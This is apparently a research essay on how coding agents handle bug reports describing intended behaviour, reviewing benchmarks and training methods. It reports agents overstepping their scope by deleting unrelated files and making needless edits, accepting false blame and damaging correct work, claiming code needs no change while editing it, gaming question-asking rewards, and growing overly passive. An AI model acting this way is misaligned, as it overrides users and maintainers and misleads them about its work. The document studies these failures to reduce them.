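An agent that treats instructions as evidence of what the user needs may fail to question its own conclusion. It could decide that the customer needs halves rounded up, conclude that the manual is wrong, and change the library. Or it could decide that the customer is confused and deliver something they never asked for. The agent would be overruling the specification in the first case and the user in the second, without approval from anyone entitled to give it.

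TiGanEval gives little protection against this. Its user owns the project, and TiGanEval ensures that the project's evidence supports the true requirements. In a works-as-designed report, the reporter usually doesn't own the project and disputes the documented rule. TiGanEval also doesn't penalise an agent for adding something unnecessary unless it breaks one of the five requirements. Agents trained only on such tasks could learn to infer too much.

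Agents already go beyond what people want. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 27% of these episodes and had gone beyond the task on its own initiative in 10%. Most of the misreadings were plausible. For example, one agent took a request for pagination to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages. On the coding tasks in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents made unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59% of cases and often acted before reading the code they depended on.

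Agents also seem to be poor at inferring the limits of their authority. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on harmless tasks with and without a statement of what it was allowed to do. Claude Code exceeded its scope in 17.1% of runs without the statement, for instance by deleting unrelated files, and in none of the runs with it. Most bug reports contain no such statement, so the person running the agent should supply one.

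### What an inferred need justifies

An agent can change the code based on an inference if the evidence shows exactly what the code should do, the change contradicts no documented rule, and it serves a request from someone who can authorise it. The payment case meets all three conditions. The owner asked for a working checkout, the logs show that timed-out payments usually succeed, and nobody wants customers to pay twice. The agent should make each retry check for an earlier charge, and tell the owner why the module does more than retry.

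If the need is well supported but meeting it would alter documented behaviour or affect other users, the agent should propose a change. For example, if the customer sends the tax office's rules, which require each charge to be rounded, with halves rounded up, the agent has strong evidence of a need and can attach the rules to its proposal for an optional setting.

When the evidence suggests what the user needs but doesn't determine the correct behaviour, the agent should ask. For example, if the customer mentions only that the totals must satisfy the tax office, the agent doesn't know whether the office rounds each charge or the whole invoice. It should get the rule or an official example from the customer before writing a patch.

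In all three cases, the agent should list each inferred requirement with its source and an observation that would prove it wrong. For the shop, it could write: "Each order must produce one charge. I inferred this from the payment logs, where most timed-out requests have a matching charge. It would be wrong if the provider later cancels those charges." The owner can check that claim in a few minutes without reading the code.

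## Declining to change correct code, and explaining why

When the evidence doesn't justify a change, the agent should leave the code alone and explain its decision to the reporter. Agents often edit the code anyway. Most research on this uses situations that only resemble a works-as-designed report, such as a report of a bug that somebody has already fixed, so the results don't apply directly.

### Bugs that somebody has already fixed

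Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, built FixedBench, a benchmark of 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified. They applied the developers' fix to each repository and then gave the agent the original bug report. The right response was to leave the executable code alone, though the agent could add tests or edit documentation. In the main experiment, the agent could run the project's tests and read its commit history, where the latest commit was the fix.

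The five models made needless edits in 35% to 65% of the tasks. How often an agent correctly left the code alone depended heavily on its instructions. The table shows this rate for two of the models under four prompts.

| Prompt | What the agent received | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Only the bug report | 60.5% | 65.0% |
| Edit | The report and a request to edit the codebase to address it | 36.5% | 56.5% |
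| Reproduce | The report and an instruction to reproduce the issue, then fix it | 47.5% | 65.5% |
| Abstain or fix | The same, but if the issue is no longer present, report that and change nothing | 88.5% | 80.5% |

Telling GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug first made it edit more often, unless the prompt also allowed it to stop there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was gone in about 80% of its runs under both the "reproduce" and the "abstain or fix" prompts, but it edited the code much more often under the first, so failing to notice the fix doesn't fully explain the edits. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents need to be told that doing nothing counts as success. Xu and Wu, who studied outdated instruction files, found that one sentence had a similarly large effect.

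More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at its highest, a difference within the margin of error. Adding a passing test for the already fixed bug raised the rate slightly more, to 70.0%.

Agents are much more disciplined when a change is needed. According to *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), about 11% of the code in an agent's patch is unnecessary on average, judging by tests. On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 models left less unnecessary code than the human developers did. Action bias seems to have a greater effect on whether an agent edits than on how much it edits.

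The "abstain or fix" prompt can also make agents more likely to leave real bugs unfixed. Gloaguen and colleagues took 150 issues that a weaker model had tried and failed to fix, left the failed patches in place, and asked agents to handle the bug reports. The code still needed changing, but with only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left it alone in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the "abstain or fix" prompt, these rates rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. The prompt did no measurable harm on ordinary bugs that nobody had tried to fix, so the risk is mostly in code that looks repaired.

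The best of these prompts would give the wrong instruction for a works-as-designed report. In FixedBench the reported behaviour no longer occurs, so the agent can find out that no fix is needed by trying to reproduce it. But if a customer reports that 12.5 cents rounds to 12, the agent can reproduce this every time, and the prompt then instructs it to fix the issue. The person running the agent should add an instruction that if the behaviour occurs but the project has documented it as intended, the agent should report that and leave the code unchanged. Nobody has tested this wording. It could make agents too willing to dismiss a complaint whenever they find a matching sentence in the manual, much as the tested prompt made them too willing to trust a bad patch.

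### Clean code and repeated requests

A reporter who gets a refusal may ask again. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to repeated refactoring requests. The 60 small Java programs in the test were 50 textbook algorithms and 10 highly graded student projects. A simulated user asked the agent to refactor the code ten times in a row without saying what to change or why.

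Most of the improvement in measured code quality came from the first request, so a sensible agent would have made one pass and then stopped. All five models kept editing, and only 454 of the 3,000 requests ended without an edit. On the algorithms, Claude Opus 4.8 first declined after about three requests on average, while the three GPT models usually continued until the tenth request or close to it. Before they first stopped, the models changed between 8 and 31 times as many lines as the original programs contained.

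Agents that declined once did not always keep declining. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped editing earliest on the algorithms, but as the requests continued it changed 6.7 times as many lines as the original code contained. Some agents edited code in the same turn in which they said it needed no changes. On the student projects, Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 71.7% of the turns in which it seemed to say so. Jiang and colleagues identified these statements by matching keywords, so some of the contradictions may be false matches.

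When agents declined, they explicitly refused in 83% of their replies, asked for a concrete goal in 61%, and said the code was already good enough in 47%. Asking for a goal is the most useful of these responses to a bug report, because the reporter may have a need they haven't explained.

It's debatable whether the agents were wrong to comply, since the simulated user owned the code and asked for the edits. In a works-as-designed report, the reporter often has no authority over the code, so the agent has less reason to give in. The study is better evidence that an agent that refuses at first may give in on a second or third request, even when the user has added no information.

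### Correct work that somebody blames

Reporters can also be mistaken about what caused their problem. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents respond when somebody wrongly blames correct work. Its benchmark, CAVE-Bench, has 365 tasks in six areas, including coding, server administration and financial transactions. In each task, the agent is given correct work or completes the work correctly itself, and is then told that this work caused a later problem.

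The workspace contains good reasons to keep the code as it is, and the fact that would disprove the claim is somewhere the agent cannot look, such as another company's system. The agent should therefore leave the code unchanged and ask for the missing evidence.

After each run, Mao and colleagues replayed a fixed set of events on the result and checked whether any event failed. In one coding task, a billing library had switched to exact whole-cent arithmetic, and somebody blamed the switch for a mismatch with the finance ledger. The replay divided 17 amounts that don't split evenly and checked that the parts added up to the original total. An agent could rewrite the function in any style without penalty if it passed this check.

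The figures cover 14 models run in Claude Code. The first column shows how often each model at least partly accepted the blame, the second how often it damaged the work, and the third how often it damaged the work even though it had cited the evidence for keeping it.

| Model | Accepted the blame | Damaged the work | Damaged it despite citing the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% | 7.4% |
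| Qwen-3.8-Max | 8.7% | 17.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% | 11.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 7.9% | 21.8% | 11.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% | 7.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% | 3.3% |
| Hy3 | 17.0% | 30.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 29.2% | 37.7% | 9.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 33.5% | 41.7% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% | 7.5% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 44.3% | 52.2% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-Flash | 58.3% | 54.3% | 1.4% |
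| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% | 1.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% | 6.8% |

The weakest models mostly accepted the blame and then made a harmful change. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 rarely accepted the blame, but in more than half of the runs where they did damage, they had first cited the evidence against the change. In a task about a website's security certificate, GPT-5.6-Sol also noted that removing the certificate setting would cut off secure connections and that no replacement existed, and then removed the setting. Maintainers should therefore check that an agent left the code unchanged, even when its explanation is sound.

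Agents did the least damage on coding tasks, but still damaged the work in about 28% of those runs. They seemed to do much more damage under pressure. Across all six areas, the damage rate was 17% when the claim was worded neutrally, 37% when it was urgent, 42% when it included supposed proof, and 46% when it appealed to authority. The rate was 31% after a mild challenge and 47% when the person followed up with a second, stronger message. These groups contain different tasks, so pressure may not explain the whole difference.

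One run shows how an agent can mistake a repeated claim for evidence. A program for online orders allowed 64 connections at once because it had needed nearly 60 during an earlier incident. A teammate said that company policy allowed only eight. Claude Opus 5 refused to lower the limit without seeing the policy. The teammate then repeated the claim and named a section of the policy. Claude Opus 5 still couldn't open the policy, but it accepted the claim as authoritative and cut the limit to eight, which brought back most of the original failures.

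Agents also sometimes damaged work they had just checked. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged 17.5% of the work it had completed in the same session, compared with 6.4% of the earlier work it took over. For some models, the rate of damage depended on the software they ran in. Grok 4.5 damaged the work in 27% of runs in Claude Code and 43% in OpenCode, another coding agent program.

Mao and colleagues tried three remedies with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, which together damaged the work in 41.9% of runs without any remedy:

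- A rule in the agent's instructions required new evidence that somebody could check in the workspace before the agent reversed or deleted verified work. This reduced the rate to 13.2%.
- A software gate blocked such actions until the agent cited that kind of evidence or a user confirmed a second time. The rate fell to 11.9%.
- A version of the gate that switched on only when the agent's recent messages showed signs of giving way reduced the rate to 10.8%.

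These are large improvements, but every complaint in the benchmark was false. An agent that ignored all complaints would have scored perfectly, so the results don't show how often the remedies would block a justified correction.

CAVE-Bench's tasks also define the existing work as correct, whereas a design dispute leaves that question open. The customer who complains about rounding is right about what the library does, and the maintainers may still decide that it should do something else. In both situations the deciding fact is outside the repository, so the agent should leave the code alone until somebody supplies that fact.

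### Holding a position without ignoring corrections

An agent can resist pressure so strongly that it ignores real bugs. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) reports that prompting an agent to be more stubborn made it give in to mistaken criticism less often, but only because it also rejected valid hints.

Bui's alternative is to have the agent write down its main claims, the evidence for each and its confidence before it reads the user's next message. When the message arrives, the agent compares it with this record:

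| The agent's confidence in the claim | The user gives no details | The user describes a specific problem |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | Keep the work and ask which case failed | Check that case, and change the work only if the check finds an error |
| Below 50% | Ask a question before editing | Fix that part and leave the rest alone |

In one test, five Gemini models reviewed patches and then received mistaken criticism. Without the record, they gave in to the criticism in 8.9% to 28.4% of cases, depending on the model. When they wrote the record before reading the criticism, the rate was at most 0.23%. Writing the same record afterwards produced very little of this improvement, which suggests that the complaint affects how an agent judges its own evidence. In a small test on 20 professional reports, however, Gemini 4.0 Argon gave in 6.7% of the time with the record and never without it.

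An agent that declines to change the code can write down its findings before it reads any reply. For the rounding report, it would record that 12.5 cents rounded to 12 in its test, that this follows the rule in the manual, and that it doesn't know whether any outside rule applies to the customer. If the customer answers only "this is obviously broken", the findings stay the same, but an amount that isn't an exact half cent would give the agent a new case to test.

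The second row of the table needs changing when the dispute is about design. Even if an agent has little confidence in the rounding rule, it shouldn't change the rule for the first customer who describes a specific problem, because only the maintainers can do that.

### How well models write the explanation

An agent that leaves the code alone still has to answer the reporter. Gön and colleagues tested IssueSupport, a system that writes replies to invalid bug reports about the Brave browser. A second model graded its replies to 159 reports, including all 48 that the researchers had classed as working as designed. It compared each reply with what Brave's maintainers had written and judged whether the reply would have succeeded.

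The works-as-designed reports were the easiest to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded with 88.2% of them when the system also gave it similar past reports and pages from the project's wiki, and with 85.4% without this material. Across all kinds of invalid report, its success rates were 64.4% with the material and 63.1% without it. Gön and colleagues highlight the 88.2%, but GPT-5.4 scored 88.9% on the same works-as-designed reports without the extra material. Each model answered each of these reports three times, giving 144 replies per model, and the two scores differ by one reply.

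There are several reasons not to read these figures as the share of reporters who would have been satisfied. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded its own replies as well as its competitors'. It could only measure agreement with the maintainers' answer, which Gön and colleagues counted as successful if the issue closed straight afterwards and the reporter didn't object. Some of those reporters may have given up. Human annotators had also already found all the graded reports invalid, so no model could make the worst mistake, telling somebody that a real bug is intended.

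Two of the published replies show what can go wrong. In the first, a user reported uneven margins around a button in Brave's sidebar. A model that had seen only the report invented a design decision and a reason for it, replying that the margins were intentional, followed the interface specification and were meant to look balanced. The margins were in fact a bug, which Brave had already fixed in a newer version.

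The second reply is about a report that a blank page was using more memory than before. The model answered that this was expected, came from recent features or updates to Chromium, and required no action from the user. Gön and colleagues present this as a high-quality reply because it correctly treats the increase as intended. The maintainer's answer was much better because it gave a reason the reporter could agree or disagree with. The maintainer explained that the extra memory, about 10 megabytes, was needed for a protection against attacks on the browser, and called this a reasonable trade-off.

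Gön and colleagues recommend that support staff review such replies before they are sent, partly because Brave's maintainers had labelled some real defects as invalid. The advice seems right for any project where a wrong refusal would be hard to notice.

### What to put in the reply

The instructions for IssueSupport said only to explain the feature in natural language. The cases in Python, GCC and Brave suggest that a good refusal should do more:

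1. Confirm what the agent observed, including the version and settings. The reporter then knows that somebody has looked, and can spot a difference like the one in compiler settings that confused felix-gcc and Guenther.
2. Cite the rule and say where it is written. Tim Peters satisfied Wecker in 2012 mostly by quoting the manual.
3. Give the reason for the rule, if the project has recorded one. If it hasn't, the agent should say so and not make one up, as the model did for the sidebar.
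4. Offer a workaround that the agent has tested. GCC's developers recommended an option for catching overflow that another commenter said was broken.
5. Explain how to ask for a change to the rule. Berger got midnight changed after Belopolsky told him where to take the argument.
6. Say what evidence would change the answer. This gives the reporter something more useful to do than repeat the complaint, and it commits the agent in advance to a standard that it can't quietly raise later.

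No published experiment has tested this combination of six parts, so it is a recommendation based on cases. A reply with all six could easily run to six paragraphs, which would be too long. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,791 comments that coding agents had left on proposed changes in 342 Python projects. Developers were less likely to act on long and complex comments. They were most likely to act on comments that included suggested code, which supports giving the reporter a workaround to paste. These are correlations, and the readers were developers, but ordinary users are unlikely to have more patience for long replies.

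In the same study, Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments that developers had left unresolved. The two most common explanations were that the agent's suggestion was incorrect and that the design it had criticised was intentional. Since agents also mistake intentional design for a fault, an agent that declines someone else's complaint may soon be corrected in the same way, which is another reason for a modest tone.

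### A reply about rounding

Suppose the customer has told the agent that the invoice totals only need to match their own spreadsheet. The agent has reproduced the result, read the manual and found the two-year-old commit that explains the rule. It could write:

> Thank you for the example. I ran the current version with a charge of 12.5 cents and also got 12. The library rounds exact half cents to the nearest even cent, so 12.5 becomes 12 and 13.5 becomes 14, as described in the "Rounding" section of the manual. The maintainers chose this rule two years ago because always rounding halves up made totals drift upwards over many invoices. I have left it unchanged because changing it would alter other customers' invoices. Your spreadsheet will give the same results if you put the charge in cents in cell A2 and use `=IF(MOD(ABS(A2),2)=0.5,TRUNC(A2),ROUND(A2,0))`. If you need the library to round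 halves up, you can open a feature request for an optional setting. A tax rule or contract that requires it would be a strong reason to add one. If you find a difference on an amount that isn't an exact half cent, it would help to post it here, because this rule wouldn't explain it and there may be a bug.

The agent never says in its reply that the customer is wrong, because the customer was right about the result and had a reasonable expectation. It also avoids saying "you're right, this is broken", because it has no evidence of that and saying so would make its refusal to change the code hard to understand.

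The workaround uses `ABS` so that refunds round correctly. A simpler formula without it gives the right answer for charges but rounds a refund of 12.5 cents to −13, where the library gives −12. An agent that tested only the customer's example before posting the simpler formula would have missed this error and caused another complaint. The workaround also assumes that the spreadsheet stores amounts in cents. If it stores dollars, converting them to cents can introduce tiny errors that stop Excel from recognising an exact half.

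If the project has no recorded reason for the rule, the second paragraph should instead end with something like "I couldn't find out why the maintainers chose this rule, so I have asked them." The defence of the design should be weaker here because a rule that nobody can explain is more likely to be an accident.

### Whether declining entrenches bad design

Maintainers might object that an agent like this would protect bad decisions, because it would find the rule, explain it politely and close the report, and the design would never change. People did this in 2012 when they refused to change Python's treatment of midnight as false, which helped to keep a poor design in place for two more years. An agent could do the same to every complaint within minutes.

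The objection is a good one, and clear explanations make the problem worse in one respect. A reporter who gets a courteous answer and a working formula has little reason to continue. Each report then looks like a resolved misunderstanding, and the maintainers may never learn that forty customers had the same one. Gön and colleagues judged the maintainers' replies by how many reports closed without an objection. A project that judges its agent the same way will reward it for making complaints disappear.

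The remedies from CAVE-Bench could also do harm here. Under the evidence rule, an agent accepts only new evidence in the workspace. In the midnight dispute, the evidence that mattered was in other people's programs and in how several of those people had independently run into trouble, so an agent that followed the rule strictly would have dismissed it. The rule is sensible as a condition for editing code, but agents shouldn't use it to decide which complaints reach the maintainers.

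When an agent declines to change the code, it should still record what the reporter was trying to do and link the report to earlier ones about the same rule. It should keep this record in the tracker, because an agent that doesn't remember earlier reports would otherwise treat a repeated complaint as new.

The record can change the agent's decision. In the rounding example, the commit explaining the rule lowered the probability that the maintainers would want a change to 0.07, or odds of 3 to 42. Asking them is better than declining once that probability passes 0.2. Suppose that each further customer with a similar need is twice as likely to turn up in a project that would accept the change as in one that would refuse it. One more complaint brings the odds to 6 to 42, a probability of about 0.13, so the agent should still decline without asking. A second brings them to 12 to 42, or about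 0.22, so the agent should then ask the maintainers and show them the accumulated complaints.

The factor of two is invented, and it applies only to independent complaints. Ten complaints from people who arrive from the same forum post are little stronger evidence than one. Even a long list of complaints is only a reason to ask the maintainers, not to change the library.

None of this helps if the maintainers don't read what the agent sends them. In a neglected project, suggesting a feature request is pointless, and the existing design stays in place whether or not it is good. The agent should then tell the reporter how long similar requests have gone unanswered, so that the reporter can decide whether to wait, keep a modified copy or use something else.

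## Training agents to ask and to hold back

A prompt can make an agent hold back, but one that is slightly wrong for the situation can also make it ignore real bugs. Training might teach the agent to judge when to hold back. The published methods mostly teach agents to ask better questions, which is only part of what handling a works-as-designed report requires.

### Why ordinary training rewards editing

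Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), this training includes rewarding patches that pass a task's tests. An agent trained to finish tasks tends to keep trying after it has stopped making progress, and may take actions that nobody authorised.

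Training tasks for coding agents are usually built so that an agent fails if it does nothing. Each SWE-bench task, for example, has at least one test that fails until the code changes, so an agent trained on such tasks is never rewarded for leaving the code alone. Gloaguen and colleagues think this kind of training probably caused the action bias they measured. That is plausible, but they didn't train a model to test it.

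Adding tasks that need no change would teach an agent to hold back only if the reward also penalised needless edits. If somebody has already fixed the bug, the hidden tests pass when the agent does nothing, but they also pass when it makes an edit that breaks nothing, so both attempts earn full marks. Tests can't distinguish asking from guessing either. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly by luck scores the same as one that would have asked.

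Many models also learn from people's preferences between possible replies. According to Gloaguen and colleagues, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that assistants trained with human feedback systematically preferred responses that matched a user's beliefs over truthful ones. In the rounding report, for example, a rater may prefer a reply that agrees with the customer over one that quotes the manual. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that coding agents show a related "task-level sycophancy", in which they accept the premise of a bug report without checking it against the code.

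Training on preference data can also discourage models from asking questions. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that this happens because annotators usually judge only the next message. At that point, a complete answer based on a guess looks better than a question whose benefit comes later.

### Rewarding questions directly

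Trinh and colleagues used HiL-Bench, their benchmark of tasks with planted gaps, to train Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model. Ask-F1, their score for how well an agent asks, is hard to use as a reward because it gives the agent a single number at the end of a long run. They replaced it with a sum:

reward = 0.3 × (questions that target a gap) − 0.1 × (other questions) + (gaps found ÷ all gaps)

A repeated question about a gap the agent has already resolved counts as one of the "other questions". In a task with four gaps, an agent that finds them all with four questions earns 1.2 + 1, or 2.2. An agent that asks nothing earns 0.

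*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), an article for the company Scale AI, describes training a model separately on 120 software tasks and 120 database tasks, then testing it on 30 new tasks of each kind. It reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on the database tasks and 17 on the software tasks. The model also completed more tasks, although the training reward has no term for whether the finished work is correct.

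Training on database tasks alone improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, rather than tricks specific to one kind of task. They may be right, but annotators planted the gaps in both sets of tasks using the same criteria, and the same model judges the questions in both. The agent could instead have learned what sort of gap these annotators tend to plant. There are also only thirty test tasks, so one task changes the pass rate by more than three percentage points.

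Frontier models may be improving at this anyway. On the software tasks, GPT-5.4 resolved 27% of the gaps by asking and GPT-5.5 resolved 55%.

### Training a separate model to write questions

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, only to write questions, and left the coding to another agent. They began with 3,000 examples of shortened issues paired with suitable questions. They then used reinforcement learning on another 1,000 issues, with a reward that averages four scores for each set of questions:

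- **Non-redundancy** is the share of questions that the shortened issue doesn't already answer.
- **Diversity** is the share that don't resemble other questions in the set or questions about other issues.
- **Answerability** is the share whose answers appear in the full issue.
- **Relevance** is the average value of the kinds of information requested, using the researchers' earlier estimates of how much each kind helps an agent.

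The order matters because a set that fails one check earns nothing and skips the rest. The first check keeps a model from asking for the exit code when the report already says the build failed with exit code 1, a question that is answerable but useless. The diversity check keeps it from asking every reporter for their software versions.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't use the coding agent's success as a reward because every training step would have required complete coding runs. They did measure it afterwards, on 250 shortened issues:

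| Questions from | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI trained without answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI trained without relevance | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 differed by only three issues, so CLARITI roughly matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. It did so partly by asking about different things. About 26.4% of its questions concerned error information, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's.

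The share of issues solved fell by a third without the answerability score, and this drop is harder to explain. Something other than unanswerable questions probably contributed to it, though Vijayvargiya and colleagues say that such questions clutter the coding agent's context and make it perform worse. The share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%. GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable about as often (33.9%), and the agent solved 29.6% of the issues with them.

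### Scoring a question by what happens next

Another approach is to score a response by how the conversation ends. Zhang and colleagues did this for factual questions with several possible meanings. Suppose five people ask the same question, but three mean one thing and two mean another. A direct answer can satisfy at most three of them, so it scores at most 0.6. If the model asks a good clarifying question, each simulated user replies according to what they meant, all five get the right answer, and the clarifying question scores 1. When all five mean the same thing, answering and asking can both score 1, and the direct answer is preferred. Training then makes the better response more likely.

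Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on examples of clarifying questions, scored 31.5 out of 100 for its final answers. Further training on outcomes raised the score to 36.5. Using an ordinary preference model to rank the questions instead lowered the score slightly, from 31.5 to 30.9, though the same method helped with Llama 2.

The model scored lower, at 29.1, when it also had to decide whether to ask, and it asked 57% of the time. In a similar test with Llama 2, the model's choice to ask or answer matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It did better at recognising unambiguous questions that it could answer correctly, which may be more useful than spotting ambiguity, but the result is modest.

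Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, they simulated a few further turns with a model playing the user, and scored the whole conversation:

reward = task result − length penalty + interactivity

The length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1. Another model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. This reward is averaged over several simulated continuations, so a question can be rewarded for leading to a good answer two turns later.

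In one coding example, a user wanted a function to split a text file into words. The untrained model wrote one that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, unasked. The trained model asked about such choices first. On a set of 600 coding problems, however, training raised the pass rate only from 9.3% to 13.0%, or to 14.0% with a different training algorithm. In a study with 201 people writing documents, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%.

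Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, used a conversation-level reward to train a 36-billion-parameter model on real repositories. Given a vague request, the model had to find the functions that a fix would need to change. A simulated user classified each of the model's questions by how much effort it took to answer. The model gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy, and lost 0.1 for each question the user could not answer and 0.5 for each one that required research, such as reading the code. Further terms rewarded finding the right functions and following the user's preferences about how to communicate.

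Training with the complete reward raised the score for finding functions from 38.6 to 56.3, and training on that score alone raised it to 56.8, so rewarding good communication reduced the gain only slightly. But the share of sessions that required little effort from the user rose from 43.7% to 75.6% with the complete reward, and fell to 42.5% with training on the score alone. This is fairly direct evidence that training on task success doesn't teach an agent to communicate well.

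Thirty-three people with programming experience then worked with the trained agent, the untrained agent and GPT-5. They rated the trained agent at 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the untrained agent and 3.79 for GPT-5. In 79% of the trained agent's sessions, they thought it had asked roughly the right number of questions. Some still complained that the agent asked generic questions or too many, and that it went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail.

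*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes a method for training a monitor for a coding agent. The monitor can allow the agent's next action, send it back with advice, or pause it and ask a person for information or authorisation. An agent needs to pause for authorisation before it edits documented behaviour. The training labels take into account what happened later in each recorded run, which the monitor doesn't know when it decides. However, each recording shows only what followed the action the agent took, so the labels are judgements about whether an intervention would have helped, not measurements.

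### How an agent can game these rewards

The simplest exploit is to ask too much. In the HiL-Bench example with four gaps, each gap found adds 0.55 to the reward, and each wasted question subtracts 0.1. An agent that found all four gaps but also asked 20 useless questions would still earn 0.2, more than by staying silent, although its Ask-F1 would be only 29%. Trinh and colleagues set the penalty low to encourage the model to explore, and its precision improved in training, so it did not end up asking that many useless questions.

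CollabLLM learned to ask too many questions. On a separate set of questions about short texts, its rate of asking rose from 16% to 53% for ambiguous questions, but also from about 10% to 28% for clear ones. The interactivity score may have encouraged this. When Sun and colleagues removed the penalty for effort, their agent asked more and more questions that the user could not easily answer.

An agent can also pack several questions into one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes this in a model trained to talk with simulated patients. It happened whether training used single replies or whole conversations, so a conversation-level reward does not prevent it by itself. HiL-Bench limits the problem by giving credit for at most one gap per question and rejecting very broad questions.

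More subtly, the agent may adapt to one simulated user. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), agents trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards in training than those trained with a more varied one. But when a different model played the user, they did worse over time, and the agents trained with the varied user eventually overtook them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns of the same problem and trains its simulated users on text written by real people.

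Training with simulated users can reintroduce sycophancy. According to *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), uncalibrated simulated users often agree with a model's errors, and an agent can learn to win their approval instead of completing the task. Zhang and colleagues used different simulated users for training and testing to guard against overfitting. Sun and colleagues tested their agent with four other models simulating the user, and its score for finding functions barely changed.

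Finally, training can teach an agent to do nothing. On one issue in Matplotlib, a plotting library, CLARITI asked no questions, while all of GPT-5's questions were unanswerable. Staying silent was sensible there, but a reward that penalises every imperfect question could teach an agent to stay silent habitually. Rewarding an agent for leaving code alone carries the same risk. If most of the training reports need no code change, the agent can score well by rejecting every report without reading it.

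### Why learning to ask does not teach an agent to decline

HiL-Bench, CLARITI and the experiment by Sun and colleagues have no tasks in which the right response is to leave the code unchanged. In these tasks, a good question only leads to a better solution, so an agent never earns a reward for declining to change the code.

The simulated users are also always entitled to what they ask for, so training with them encourages an agent to treat an answer as an instruction. If the customer confirmed that 12.5 cents should become 13, the agent would probably change the library.

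These rewards would even discourage the best question for that report, which is what the customer uses the totals for. CLARITI's reward would count the question as unanswerable because the issue doesn't mention how the totals are used, and Sun and colleagues' simulated user would probably refuse to answer it. The question would also score lower because CLARITI gives a low weight to expected behaviour, the closest of its six categories.

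### A training mix for works-as-designed reports

Gloaguen and colleagues leave open how to cure action bias without making agents too passive. What follows is a proposal assembled from published parts, and its numbers are invented. It uses four kinds of report:

- **Real defects** come from ordinary issues with hidden tests. Some should contain a failed earlier patch, as in one of Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, so that the agent can't assume that a recent fix worked.
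- **Conforming behaviour** comes from reports that maintainers closed as misunderstandings, such as the 97 that Ran and colleagues found in three Python projects. Somebody has to check these labels first, because maintainers sometimes close real defects as invalid.
- **Faulty specifications** come from reports that maintainers rejected and later accepted, such as the one about midnight. The agent gets the repository as it was before the change.
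- **Undecidable cases** are made by removing the decisive evidence from other reports, much as HiL-Bench's annotators removed requirements. Only a simulated maintainer knows the answer, which is sometimes to change the code and sometimes to keep it.

The agent can change the code, decline and explain, or refer the question to the maintainer with the code untouched:

| Report | Share of training | Change without asking | Decline | Refer |
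|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real defect | 40% | 1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Conforming behaviour | 40% | −2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Faulty specification | 10% | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Undecidable | 10% | −2 | −1 | 1 |

An agent that always chose the right response, and whose patches all worked, would average 1. One that always changed the code would average −0.8, even if every real fix worked. Always declining would average −0.2, and always referring would average 0.36. *Knowing When to Stop* has a similar safeguard in its benchmark, where an agent that asks for help at the first error fails some tasks and one that never asks fails others.

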